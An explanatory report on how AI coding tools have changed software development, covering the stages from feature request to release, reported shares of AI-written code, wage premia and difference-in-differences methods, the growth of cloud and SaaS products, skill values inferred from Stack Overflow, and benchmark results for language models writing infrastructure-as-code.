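# How generative AI changed software development: cloud and tooling complexity, skill requirements and engineers' pay

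## Software work, coding tools and pay: the basics

Generative AI coding tools write, edit and test code, starting from a plain-language request or from code a developer has begun. They run on large language models, the same technology as chatbots. GitHub Copilot, the first to be widely used, came out in June 2022 and suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. Since 2025, tools have been able to take a written description of a task, change files throughout a project, run the tests and return a complete set of proposed changes.

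Software engineers adopted generative AI earlier than workers in most other occupations. Part of their pay has rewarded knowledge that takes years to build, both of programming languages and of the cloud providers, subscriptions and configuration files that a modern program has to work with. Generative AI should affect that pay by making code easier to write, but it could raise or lower it, because writing code is only part of the job.

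### One change, from request to operation

Suppose customers of an online shop keep asking for invoices they can download. Customer support tells the product manager, who decides what the shop's software should do next. The product manager describes the request in an issue tracker, a shared list of tasks, and people discuss it there. Should the invoice be a PDF or a web page? Should people who buy without an account get one? Some of the hardest thinking may happen at this stage, before anyone writes code.

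Design comes next. A developer can often design a small change alone in ten minutes, but invoices contain names and addresses, so an experienced engineer will probably want a say in the design. The engineer decides where the shop keeps the files, who may open them, and whether the shop produces the PDFs itself or pays another company to do it.

That last choice comes up constantly. A cloud service is computing capacity or a ready-made function, such as file storage or a database, that a provider runs in its own data centres and rents out over the internet, usually charging by use. Software as a service (SaaS) is a complete application that the vendor runs and the customer pays for by subscription. The shop probably already uses SaaS to send its emails and keep its accounts. The range of these products has grown for years.

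The developer writes the code on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't change the main codebase, and periodically groups related changes into a commit, a labelled step that the team can later reverse. The invoices also need a new storage area, and the shop's server needs permission to write to it. A developer can set this up manually on the cloud provider's website, but many teams prefer infrastructure as code, which means writing files that describe servers, networks, databases and permissions so that a program can create them. These files then go through the same steps as the rest of the code.

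When the work looks complete, the developer opens a pull request, which submits the changes for review before they join the main codebase. A colleague reads them, asks for revisions and eventually merges them. Meanwhile, a server runs automated tests, small programs that check whether the new code works and whether it has broken anything that worked before. Larger firms add more checks. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, describe a security scan and a formal approval before release, rules on which employees may access live systems, and a log of every change.

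A release is a version of the software that the team makes available to users, with a version number and a list of changes. A release manager or platform team usually manages this step, though many web companies release several times a day with little formality. The next stage is operation, in which on-call engineers watch for errors, slow pages and unexpected bills. If the storage permission is wrong, one of them has to find out why, even at night.

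In a start-up, one person may do all of this, while a bank divides the steps among departments, some of which write none of the product's code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the middle of the sequence, from issue to release, as the standard one for projects on GitHub, the platform where a large part of the world's developers store and review their code.

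### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete tools came first. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. Copilot reads the code and comments around the cursor and suggests what might come next, from the rest of a line to a whole function. In the invoice example, a developer would start typing a function that adds up the order, and Copilot would suggest the rest. Rivals followed, with Codeium in late 2022, Cursor in March 2023 and Amazon's CodeWhisperer a month later.

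Use of a new tool lags well behind its launch, particularly in big companies, where legal, security and purchasing staff must vet the vendor before employees can install it. GitHub began selling a version of Copilot for enterprises in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 multinational firms, all existing GitHub customers, and found that 62% had adopted it by mid-2025.

Chatbots were an intermediate step between autocomplete and later coding tools. Developers pasted in an error message or a puzzling piece of code, then copied the answer into their own code. In September 2023, Copilot and Cursor put the chat window in the code editor, which reduced the copying, but developers still had to fit the pieces of code together themselves.

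Coding agents removed much of that work. A coding agent plans and carries out a software task, editing files and running commands itself. From early 2025, several tools worked this way alongside the developer, including Cursor, Copilot's agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. The developer types a request such as "add a downloadable invoice to the order page". The agent finds the page, edits the files it identifies as relevant and runs the tests. If any fail, it reads the errors and tries again. The developer watches and approves changes or interrupts.

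The third generation of coding tools can work alone. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that developers can assign issues to as they would to a colleague. It starts a cloud virtual machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request. It then notifies the developer, whose first real contact with the code is reviewing it. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can work either this way or interactively, so the line between autonomous and interactive agents is blurry. Demirer and colleagues say it depends more on the size of the task and the amount of supervision than on the technology.

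Their paper also maps each generation onto the stages of production. A tool "augments" a stage if the developer still does the work but produces more per hour. It "partially automates" a stage if it produces the output itself but a person must review it before it can be used. A tool would fully automate a stage if its output needed no review.

| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
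|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (2022) | Augments | No role | No role | No role |
| Agent alongside the developer (early 2025) | Partly automates | Partly automates | Augments | No role |
| Agent working alone (May 2025) | Partly or fully automates | Partly or fully automates | Partly or fully automates | No role |

This is a modelling assumption from May 2026, not a measurement, and nothing prevents a firm from letting an agent prepare a release. It does show each generation of tools taking on later steps in the process, so that people increasingly review work they did not do. The table omits requests and design, but Demirer and colleagues suggest that the same logic applies there, since a model can propose designs or features but somebody still has to judge which are worth having.

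### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic's engineers are about as far along as anyone in using AI to write code. The company filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline from the filing's disclosures about Anthropic's model, Claude. The amended filing of November 2 said that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to the Chinese financial news report *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026). The amended filing also said that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

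The share of Google's new code generated by AI and reviewed by engineers also rose, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% by April 2026 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*; EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). But in October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026).

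The 75% and 88% figures are compatible because the first measures who wrote the code, while the second measures whether the work would have come out right, or happened at all, without a human. If an engineer tells an agent what to build, rejects its first attempt and accepts the second, AI has written all of the code, but the change still needed a human.

The effect on a whole organisation's speed is a separate question. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to an interview summary in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both may be right, since AI can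 contribute a good deal to progress without yet making it significantly faster.

The share of code written by AI reveals little about how much code developers still write themselves. If a developer keeps writing 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900, AI writes 90% of the code, but the developer types as much as before. Anthropic's two figures leave room for something similar. If output per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level and Claude writes 90% of it, the remaining 10% is four and a half times an engineer's entire 2024 output. Handwritten code would have shrunk only if Claude's share exceeded about 98%. It may well exceed that, since the reported share is "over 90%". The two figures also cover slightly different periods and perhaps different units, so this calculation is not an estimate of how Anthropic's engineers spend their time.

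The share of code generated by AI also doesn't measure whether the code was good, how long someone spent checking it, or whether it reached users. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted all three generations of tools produced about 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. Companies also count the share differently, and Google has not said publicly whether its percentage refers to lines, commits or merged changes. Google and Anthropic both sell coding models, so their engineers are not typical. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, and on average they estimated that AI had generated "or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That is much lower than the Google and Anthropic figures, even though Sonar's definition is looser. EconoTimes points out that nobody has measured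 the share for the whole industry.

### Two premiums

The software wage premium is how much more software engineers earn than workers of similar education, experience and location in other occupations. A fair comparison has to account for these factors because engineers are more likely than most people to hold degrees and live in expensive cities. If a software engineer earns $2,000 a week and a comparable worker in another occupation earns $1,500, the premium is a third.

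The AI-skill premium is how much higher pay is for jobs or workers with AI skills than for similar ones in the same occupation without them. For example, if two engineering jobs are identical except that one requires experience building products on language models, and that job pays $2,200 while the other pays $2,000, the premium is 10%. Jobs in other fields, such as marketing, can also have an AI-skill premium.

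The AI-skill premium cannot show that software pay is holding up, though people often cite it as evidence. For example, a small group of engineers with AI skills could get large raises while everyone else in software gets none and pay in other occupations grows by 4%. The AI-skill premium would then rise, but the software wage premium would fall if the group were small enough.

### Telling AI's effect from everything else

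To find out whether AI changed either premium, researchers need a way to identify the workers it affected. Many use AI exposure, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that language models can do or speed up. If a model could help with ten of an occupation's twenty tasks, the occupation's exposure is 50%. Exposure doesn't measure whether anybody in the occupation uses a model, so the same job gets the same score at an employer that bans the tools and at one that buys them for everybody.

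Researchers then commonly apply difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a group that is unaffected or not yet affected. In an invented example, software engineers, who have high exposure, earn $2,000 a week before the tools arrive and $2,060 afterwards. Construction site managers, who have low exposure, go from $1,500 to $1,560. Engineers' pay rose by 3% and site managers' by 4%, so the estimated effect of AI on engineers' pay is minus one percentage point, even though their pay went up.

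Both groups gained $60, so the same method applied to dollar amounts gives an effect of zero. Both calculations are correct, but economists generally use proportional changes for wages because a premium is a ratio. Here the premium fell from 33.3% to 32.1%.

The method assumes that, without AI, the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate. This is a strong assumption for software after 2022, because the industry had other troubles. Among the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample that never adopted Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024, so a study that attributed the whole decline in hiring to AI would overstate Copilot's effect. Comparing firms that adopted Copilot with firms that did not is also problematic, because the early adopters were larger and were already hiring more people before Copilot existed.

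Raymond (of MIT) and Dillon (of Microsoft, which owns GitHub) avoid much of this problem by using the timing of contract reviews. Large customers review their GitHub contracts on a regular schedule, and in their sample those schedules predate Copilot. Buying Copilot was easier during a review, when lawyers and security staff were already involved. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for one. Comparing firms with early and late reviews is therefore fairly close to an experiment in which review dates determine which firms get the tool first. The study also uses records of actual purchases instead of exposure scores, and few studies of pay have evidence as good.

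Three questions cover how coding tools have affected software engineers since 2022. How has the work changed at each stage, from a customer's request to a running system? Which skills do engineers now need, and do they still need detailed knowledge of code and cloud services? How have pay differences changed, both between software and other occupations and among software engineers?

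## Counts of cloud services and business software, and what knowing them was worth

An engineer has more to learn about cloud services and subscriptions when a program uses many of them and when knowing one product helps little with the next.

### A small application and its services

Suppose two people build a website that rents sheet music to choirs for $5 a month. The site has a catalogue, a page for each piece and a download button, and a competent developer could write it in a few days. But it also needs somewhere to run, a database, a way to charge cards and several other things the founders don't want to build. The table shows one plausible set of services, most of them from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

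| Need | One possible choice | Knowledge tied to the vendor | Knowledge that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | AWS Elastic Beanstalk | Its configuration files and commands | How a web server handles requests |
| Database | Amazon RDS | Backup settings and prices | SQL, table design |
| Permissions | AWS IAM | The syntax of its rules, the names of the actions they allow | Giving each program only the access it needs |
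| Login | Auth0 | Its code library and settings pages | Sessions, password resets, common login standards |
| Payments | Stripe | The names and format of its messages | Failed cards, refunds, duplicate messages |
| Email | Amazon SES | Sending limits, how to get them raised | Proving that a sender owns an address |
| Deployment | GitHub Actions | The syntax of its workflow files | Testing before release, undoing a bad release |
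| Monitoring | Amazon CloudWatch | Its query language and alarm settings | Knowing which errors matter |

When a choir director subscribes, Auth0 creates the account and the site sends the director to Stripe to enter a card. Stripe sends the site a message once the payment succeeds. The site then marks the subscription as paid in the database and uses SES to email a receipt. Stripe's message may arrive twice, so the code has to avoid sending two receipts. A developer who has learned this with Stripe will expect duplicate messages from any payment company, but will have to look up the new company's message names and how it proves that a message is genuine.

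Some vendors are much easier to replace than others. The founders could change the email service by editing one function and a few records that prove the site may send mail from its address. The permission rules are harder to move because they refer to the database, the file storage and everything else by their AWS names.

Even deciding where to run the site takes some study. *When Did Every AWS Service Launch?* (Jamieson, 2026) gives launch dates between 2006 and 2017 for at least six AWS services that could do it: EC2, Elastic Beanstalk, Lambda, ECS, Lightsail and EKS. EC2 rents out a virtual server that the customer sets up, Elastic Beanstalk takes the customer's code and handles the server, and Lambda runs code without the customer setting up a server. Almost any of the six would do for a site with fifty choirs, but the founders have to learn a fair amount to know that.

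Knowledge of particular products also goes out of date. AWS has renamed its search service, its single sign-on and its stream-processing service, and Jamieson describes its original workflow service as largely superseded. Even Jamieson, who works for AWS, could not find one page with all the launch dates, and so used an AI assistant connected to AWS's documentation to help compile the list.

### Counting the products

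AWS described itself as having more than 200 services in Salesforce's *Amazon Web Services (AWS)*, an exhibitor listing from 2022, and more than 240 in a later description on Ferrari's website. According to the summary in AWS News Feed's *20 years in the AWS Cloud* (2026), AWS's anniversary post of March 2026 also gave over 240 and added that AWS launches thousands of new features a year. The number of services therefore probably understates how much there is to keep up with, although any one engineer needs only some of them. Jamieson's list, for example, includes a service for communicating with satellites, while the choir site uses five AWS services.

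Many engineers also work with open-source tools that belong to no single cloud provider. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit, hosts many of these, including Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers and restarts them when they fail. The foundation had three projects in 2016, 14 in 2017 and over 120 by 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Security and opportunity collide as cloud analyst assesses KubeCon NA day 1* (2022). In its annual report for 2025, CNCF (2026) counted more than 230.

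The foundation also publishes a map of the whole field, the "landscape", which includes commercial products and projects it doesn't host. On GitHub, CNCF describes it only as containing "hundreds of projects and products". CNCF's *Trail Map* gives a guideline of at least 300 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks by other users, for inclusion. A lower threshold would make the landscape bigger even if no one wrote a new tool.

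Counts of business applications measure something different, since most of a company's subscriptions have nothing to do with programming. *Businesses at Work 2025* (2025) found that Okta's customers used an average of 101 applications in 2024, the first time the average had passed 100. The average was 114 in the United States and 46 in Japan. The most popular applications included AWS and GitHub, but also Zoom, Docusign and Salesforce.

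BetterCloud's *The 2026 State of SaaS report* (2026), a survey of 525 IT and security professionals, found that the average number of applications per organisation had risen by 11% in a year. The average organisation had 27 AI-powered applications, about 22% of its total, which implies roughly 120 applications in all. Torii's *The SaaS Benchmark Annual Report 2026* (2026) put the average at 831 applications per organisation.

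Most of the gap comes from differences in method. Okta sells a service that lets employees sign in to all their work applications with one account. It counts the applications that customers have connected to that service, which leaves out any that employees log in to separately. BetterCloud asked IT staff, who can report only the applications they know about. Torii's software also uses data on browser activity and direct sign-ups, so its total may well include a free tool that one employee tried briefly.

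Torii's breakdown supports this explanation. IT departments had never reviewed 61.3% of the applications it found, and had blocked another 17.1%. They had formally approved only 15.5%, or about 129 of the 831, which is fairly close to the other two counts. The counts agree less closely than they appear to, though, because BetterCloud's respondents said IT had approved only 56% of the applications in their much smaller total.

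Okta, BetterCloud and Torii all sell software for managing applications or access to them, so a high count helps their marketing. Their customers also probably have more subscriptions than most companies, since a company with only a few has little reason to pay for a product to track them. Torii found that the average employee used 40 applications, and no individual has to know 831, or even 101.

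### Why tools multiplied, and what they cost

In October 2020, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk gave an influential explanation in *The Developer Experience Gap*. Cloud computing and open-source software had given developers almost any component they could want, but left them to join the components together and keep them working. O'Grady called this the developer experience gap. He contrasted software development with the first iPhone, which faded out the music when a call came in. Apple could arrange that because it controlled both the phone and the music player, but no company controls all the tools that take code from a developer's first line to a live system.

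O'Grady also argued that no vendor could close the gap alone. Companies no longer built their applications in one language on one kind of database, so even AWS couldn't supply every part. Buyers also remembered Microsoft's attempt to own everything and were wary of letting another company try.

Calcado adds a cultural reason in *AI is not the engineer we wanted, but it might be*. In the early days of web applications, developers considered it heresy to let an outside company handle logins or payments. Start-ups that used Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites quickly, changed that in the early 2010s by handing over as much as they could. Stripe, Auth0 and SendGrid grew to meet the demand. By the late 2010s, in Calcado's account, building business software largely meant joining ready-made parts with some custom logic.

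Each part saves the work of building it but creates other work. The choir site's founders have to find login services, compare their prices and limits, and read the documentation of the one they pick. They then have to write code that connects it to the database and the payment system, and maintain the connection as keys expire, prices change and vendors withdraw old versions of their interfaces.

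*Empirical Analysis of Cloud-Edge Infrastructure Complexity* (2026) draws on 101 interviews with practitioners. Difficulty with deployment came up in 38.6% of the interviews, and difficulty getting newcomers started in 35.6%. Practitioners described spending significant time on infrastructure as code and on "glue code", which connects services but does nothing for users directly. The percentages reflect how many people raised a problem, so they can't be converted into hours. The systems studied are also harder than most because they are split between data centres and equipment closer to the user.

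*Exploring Challenges in Developing Edge-Cloud-Native Applications Across Multiple Business Domains* (2026) argues that routine jobs such as deploying an application now require both general cloud expertise and knowledge of a specific platform. Cloud providers had promised to spare customers that kind of work. Small firms may suffer most, because a team of two like the choir site's can't hire a specialist for each platform as a bank can.

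Maintenance includes keeping track of who has access to what. In BetterCloud's survey, 18% of organisations had suffered a data breach in the previous year because a former employee still had access. Switching off someone's main login may not be enough, because separate permissions they granted to other applications can stay active. Programs need access too. Smith (2026) reports in *Businesses at Work 2026* that the average number of access requests per company among Okta's customers more than doubled in a year.

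### Earlier attempts to simplify

Vendors tried to hide this complexity long before language models could write code. Salesforce launched Force.com in 2007 and Google launched App Engine in 2008. Both were managed platforms, where the developer supplied the code and the vendor ran everything underneath. They were easier to use than a collection of separate services, but they supported few programming languages, so many existing programs couldn't run on them. Cloud Foundry launched in 2011 with support for Java, JavaScript and Ruby.

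Netlify instead connected other companies' products behind a single workflow. A developer submits a change in the usual way, and Netlify builds and publishes the site, using outside services for search or security checks. RedMonk considered this a good experience for the limited range of projects it suited. The choir site would fit comfortably within that range. If the founders later wanted to turn scanned scores into practice recordings, which might take an hour of computing for each piece, they would probably have to run that part elsewhere and learn another service.

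Large companies often build an internal developer platform. One team chooses the hosting, database and monitoring for everyone, and other developers request what they need through a form or a command. Fewer people then have to understand the underlying services, but the platform team has to understand them very well. O'Grady's colleague Governor observed in a reply, *Addressing The Developer Experience Gap. Newcode or Gluecode*, that the automated pipelines that carry code to release were still hard to build and maintain.

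The remedies also added to the number of products. O'Grady (2025), in *AI Tooling, Evolution and The Promiscuity of Modern Developers*, recalls that dozens of organisations contacted RedMonk after the 2020 essay to say they were working on the same problem. Each had a slightly different solution, so companies struggled to compare them and the market grew slowly. O'Grady saw some of the same pattern in AI coding tools, listing 17 in July 2025 and calling the list far from complete. Most focused on one part of development and left the rest to customers and partners.

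### Building instead of buying

If AI makes code cheap, companies might write more of their own software and rent less. Calcado expects AI to disrupt internal tools and business SaaS in particular, because many of these products are little more than forms on top of a database. For example, a company that pays for a holiday-booking system could ask a coding agent to build one instead.

This wouldn't necessarily shorten the list of services a company depends on. Calcado argues that AI can build such applications because reusable parts already exist for the hard bits. The homemade holiday-booking system would still need hosting, a database, logins and email, so the company might cancel one subscription and take on several components. Somebody would also have to maintain it. In *devtools startups*, mxstbr summarises a related argument that vendors usually make for buying, which is that they have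 spent years on the problem and learned things that would take a customer a long time to find out.

The 2026 figures show no overall fall in the number of applications. BetterCloud's 11% rise came after two years in which companies had deliberately cut back, and BetterCloud attributes the rise to AI. Torii found 694 new AI applications in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure, and says that companies added them without replacing older software. In its *Enterprise AI Index*, Okta found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026.

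But some applications may have replaced others without affecting the totals. BetterCloud's count rose by about 12 applications, while the average organisation had 27 AI-powered ones. If it had fewer than 15 of those a year earlier, the number of its other applications must have fallen. Some of the 27 are presumably old products to which vendors added AI features, which would make the comparison harder.

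The survey's average for mid-sized companies rose 41%, from 116 applications to 164. If these companies made up a third of the sample in both years, that alone would have raised the overall average by 16, which is more than it actually rose. Either other companies cut back or the mix of respondents changed. A survey that followed the same companies over time and recorded what they cancelled, built and spent would be more informative. For now, the prediction that AI will reduce the amount of software companies use has little support, though the counts are too crude to rule out that this has begun in some places.

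### What knowledge of tools was worth

Questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, have tags that name the tools and concepts involved. In *Using digital traces to analyze software work*, Feng, Wachs and colleagues (2026) used these tags to list software skills and estimate what each was worth.

The site has about 66,000 tags. The researchers kept the 5,083 that appeared at least 1,000 times and did not refer to programming languages, which they studied separately. An algorithm then grouped tags that tend to appear on the same questions. After removing loosely attached tags and very small groups, the researchers had 237 groups containing 4,054 tags and treated each group as a skill. They credited a user with a skill only if that user had answered questions about it, since asking a question is hardly evidence of expertise.

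The researchers had no salary data for Stack Overflow's users, so they estimated salaries from the site's 2023 developer survey, in which about 12,000 people in the United States reported their pay and the tools they used. For each user, they found the 300 respondents with the most similar tools and averaged their salaries, giving more weight to those with more tools in common. If a user shared three tools with a respondent who earned $150,000 and one tool with a respondent who earned $110,000, the estimate based on those two alone would be $140,000. The value of a skill is the average of these estimates, weighted by how many answers each user posted about it.

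To check the values, Feng and colleagues took 3,949 job adverts with salaries from Hacker News, a technology forum, and matched the work described in each advert to the 237 skills. When the average value of the required skills was 10% higher, the salary was about 9% higher. That is a surprisingly good match for such an indirect method, although adverts on Hacker News are unlikely to represent software jobs at banks or hospitals.

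A follow-up paper, *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (Wachs, Feng and colleagues, 2026), lists the ten skills with the lowest values and the ten with the highest. The table shows some of each.

| Skill | Inferred US salary |
|---|---|
| WordPress themes with custom plugins | $98,408 |
| PDF reports generated from web content | $105,580 |
| Payment systems in online shops | $107,652 |
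| Web forms that check what users enter | $110,132 |
| Automated build and release with Kubernetes and Maven | $147,067 |
| Real-time data pipelines | $148,385 |
| User interfaces for iPhone and iPad apps | $152,063 |

Connecting a payment system, as the choir site's founders have to do, is among the lowest-paid skills. Automating releases with Kubernetes is worth 37% more. Wachs and colleagues describe the low-value skills as mature and widespread after two decades of commoditisation. This fits Calcado's history, in which companies like Stripe took over the difficult part of payments and left work that many more developers could do.

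In these rankings, knowledge tied to a single vendor isn't consistently worth less than knowledge that can be used elsewhere. Building iPhone apps requires learning Apple's own tools, and it ranks first. Kubernetes, which runs on all the large clouds, is also near the top, but knowledge of web forms, which can be used almost anywhere, is near the bottom. The number of other people who can do the work seems to matter more than whether the knowledge is portable.

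Stack Overflow data also give a rough idea of how far experience carries over. Feng and colleagues found that, in a given year, a user had a 14.3% chance of taking up a skill closely related to those they already had, and a 0.9% chance of taking up an unrelated one. This may be because related tools are easier to learn, but people also tend to get jobs similar to their previous ones. Users generally moved into lower-value skills, perhaps because these were easier. Python users were an exception and tended to move into higher-value ones.

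The dollar values come from the pay of people who use similar tools, so they don't estimate what a person would gain by learning a skill. Those people may also have more experience, live in more expensive cities or work for richer companies. A WordPress developer who learns Kubernetes shouldn't expect a raise of nearly $50,000. Each estimate also averages the salaries of up to 300 people, most of whom use many tools, and this blurs differences.

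The values also cannot show whether AI has lowered the value of any of these skills. Feng and colleagues used a single list of skills for the whole period, and the posts they studied end in June 2023, when the main AI coding tools still worked by autocomplete. Developers have since taken many of their questions to AI, and activity on Stack Overflow has dropped so much that the team plans to look for skills in code on GitHub instead.

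## Tests of language models on cloud configuration and choice of services

An engineer setting up a cloud service needs to know which of several similar products to choose, what the settings are called and how to write the permission rules. Language models can supply much of this knowledge, and researchers have tested how reliably the models do so.

### From a request to a running service

Take the online shop that wants to let customers download invoices. A developer might ask a coding agent: "Create a private storage bucket for invoices and let the shop's server save files in it." A bucket is AWS's name for a storage area. The agent would search the shop's existing infrastructure code for the server's role, the identity under which the server uses AWS. It would then write something like this:

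```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "invoices" {
  bucket = "shop-invoices"
}

resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "save_invoices" {
  role = aws_iam_role.shop_server.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = "s3:PutObject"
      Resource = "${aws_s3_bucket.invoices.arn}/*"
    }]
  })
}
```

This code is for Terraform, the leading infrastructure-as-code tool. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts its market share at 62%. The first block creates the bucket, and the second allows the server to put files in it. AWS makes new buckets private by default, so keeping this one private needs no code.

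Terraform's `plan` command works out what Terraform would create, change or delete, and its `apply` command makes those changes. Researchers use these commands and some other tools to check code that language models write.

| Check | How it works | A mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and settings | `terraform validate` reads the files without changing anything | The model adds `private = true`, a setting that buckets don't have |
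| Planned changes | `terraform plan` lists what Terraform would do | The model uses a variable for the bucket's name but never gives it a value |
| Deployment | `terraform apply` creates everything in a test account | Another AWS customer already has a bucket called "shop-invoices" |
| Intent | A program compares the code with a list of what the request requires | The server may read invoices but not save them |
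| Security | A scanner compares the code with a list of rules | The server may write to every bucket the shop owns |

A failed validation, plan or deployment produces an error message that an agent can read before trying again. But if a server can read invoices but not save them, no error appears until a customer places an order. To test for this, researchers have to write down beforehand exactly what each request requires, which a company using an agent probably won't have done.

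### Early scores and a faulty benchmark

In 2024, Kon and colleagues published IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 requests for Terraform code. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 19% of them right on its first attempt, compared with 87% on a set of ordinary Python exercises. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), which updates IaC-Eval for current versions of Terraform, cites this gap as a reason to test infrastructure code separately.

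*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) reported problems with the IaC-Eval benchmark. Only 59% of the benchmark's reference scripts, which were supposed to show a correct answer to each request, passed the planning check. That didn't directly lower the models' scores, because the benchmark checked their code against separate rules about what each request required. However, 117 of the 458 sets of rules also contained mistakes or were so strict that they could reject a correct answer.

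After the researchers repaired the scripts and the rules, GPT-4o wrote valid code for 37% of the requests. For 27% of all requests, the code was valid and also did what was asked. The benchmark's faults therefore explain only part of the early difficulty.

Most of GPT-4o's errors involved settings. It used 326 that Terraform didn't accept and left out 140 that Terraform required. To see whether the model's knowledge was out of date, Nekrasov and colleagues looked for each rejected setting in the release notes of Terraform's AWS component. Only 5% were old settings that Terraform had withdrawn. The researchers classed the rest as invented, although their method would also count a real setting as invented if it was in the wrong place. Giving the model relevant documentation raised its overall success rate from 27% to 63%.

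Documentation helped less when code was valid but didn't match the request. For example, one request was for a "serverless" messaging cluster with three brokers, the servers that pass messages on. GPT-4o wrote code for an ordinary cluster, which counted as an error. But customers don't choose the number of brokers in a serverless cluster, so the request was contradictory, and a careful engineer would have asked which part mattered.

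### Second attempts and fifteenth attempts

IaC-Eval tested models on writing new code, but much infrastructure work is changing what a company already has. For *SWE-InfraBench*, Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks of this kind from 34 codebases. For each task, they removed a piece of code, described what it should do and asked a model to write the missing code. The codebases used AWS's Cloud Development Kit, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in a language such as Python. Automated tests checked the results without deploying them.

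The paper is from 2026, but the 20 models it tested date from early 2025 or before. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 34% of the tasks on its first attempt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 29%, DeepSeek R1 24% and OpenAI's o3 23%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36% of the tasks when it had two independent attempts at each, and 64% when it saw the full output of the failed tests before its second attempt. Tarasova and colleagues warn that the higher figure may be too optimistic, because the error messages often contained the exact values that the tests expected. Error messages at work seldom include the correct values.

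Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, allowed many more attempts and actually deployed the results. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 requests that cover 58 AWS services. The models answered in CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code language. After a failed attempt, the model at first learned only which check it had failed, but it saw the full error message if it kept failing.

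The six models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. On average, their output deployed for 25% of the requests on the first attempt, 52% within five attempts and 75% within fifteen. Claude 3.5 reached 96% and Claude 3.7 93%, but GPT-4o did not get past 55%.

All six models passed 90% only when a cloud engineer also gave them hints, with up to 25 attempts. The engineer could consult the reference solutions, and some hints nearly stated the answer, such as one that gave the exact range of network addresses to add. The result therefore shows that these models could follow an expert's corrections, but doesn't show that they could complete the tasks without an expert.

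Code that deploys may still be wrong. In a sample of 51 requests, only 25% of the final files contained all the resources and settings that the request called for. The files passed 75% of the security rules, but only 8% of files passed every rule that applied to them. The second figure is much lower because a file that breaks even one rule doesn't count. For example, a file with an independent 75% chance of passing each of nine rules would pass all nine about 8% of the time.

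### Security in newer models

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (May 2026), Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model. They call the Claude model Opus 4 but list the model identifier for Opus 4.5. They took 17 requests from IaC-Eval that involved file storage, encryption keys or private networks. Each request had six versions with different amounts of security advice, and each model answered every version five times, for a total of 510 attempts per model.

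The researchers then ran two security scanners on the valid files. Checkov checks code against a long list of policies, such as those on encryption, access and logging. Trivy has its own list of misconfigurations, and the researchers counted only those it rated medium severity or higher.

| Model | Valid code | Valid code that also passed planning | No serious Trivy findings | Passed every Checkov rule |
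|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 62% | 16% | 1% |
| Claude Opus | 80% | 71% | 93% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 59% | 79% | 2% |

The first two columns of results are shares of all 510 attempts. The scanner results cover only valid files from the most detailed prompts, which listed the scanners' rules. These results are not comparable with GPT-4's 19% in 2024, which counted only code that also did what the request asked.

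Across all the models in the study, 346 of the 413 plans that failed did so because the code declared a variable without giving it a value. Many teams keep such values in a separate file, which the test didn't provide, so some of this code might have worked in a real project.

Models rarely made their code secure unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt didn't mention security, none of the three models in the table produced a file that passed every Checkov rule. Detailed security advice helped Claude a great deal, but GPT-5.4 did worse with detailed advice than with general advice, and 24 of its files passed Trivy instead of 51. With detailed advice, it often attempted more elaborate designs and got them wrong. In some, an encryption key depended on a log and the log depended on the key, so Terraform could create neither.

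Vargas and colleagues also tested four smaller models that anyone can download. One of them, WizardCoder 33B, wrote valid code almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none of its files passed Checkov, which scans for security problems.

However, a Checkov failure isn't necessarily a security hole. The files most often broke two rules, which required buckets to send event notifications and to keep a copy of their contents in another region. The shop's invoice bucket could probably do without either, and the second copy would add to the bill. Trivy's results are a better guide here to mistakes that matter.

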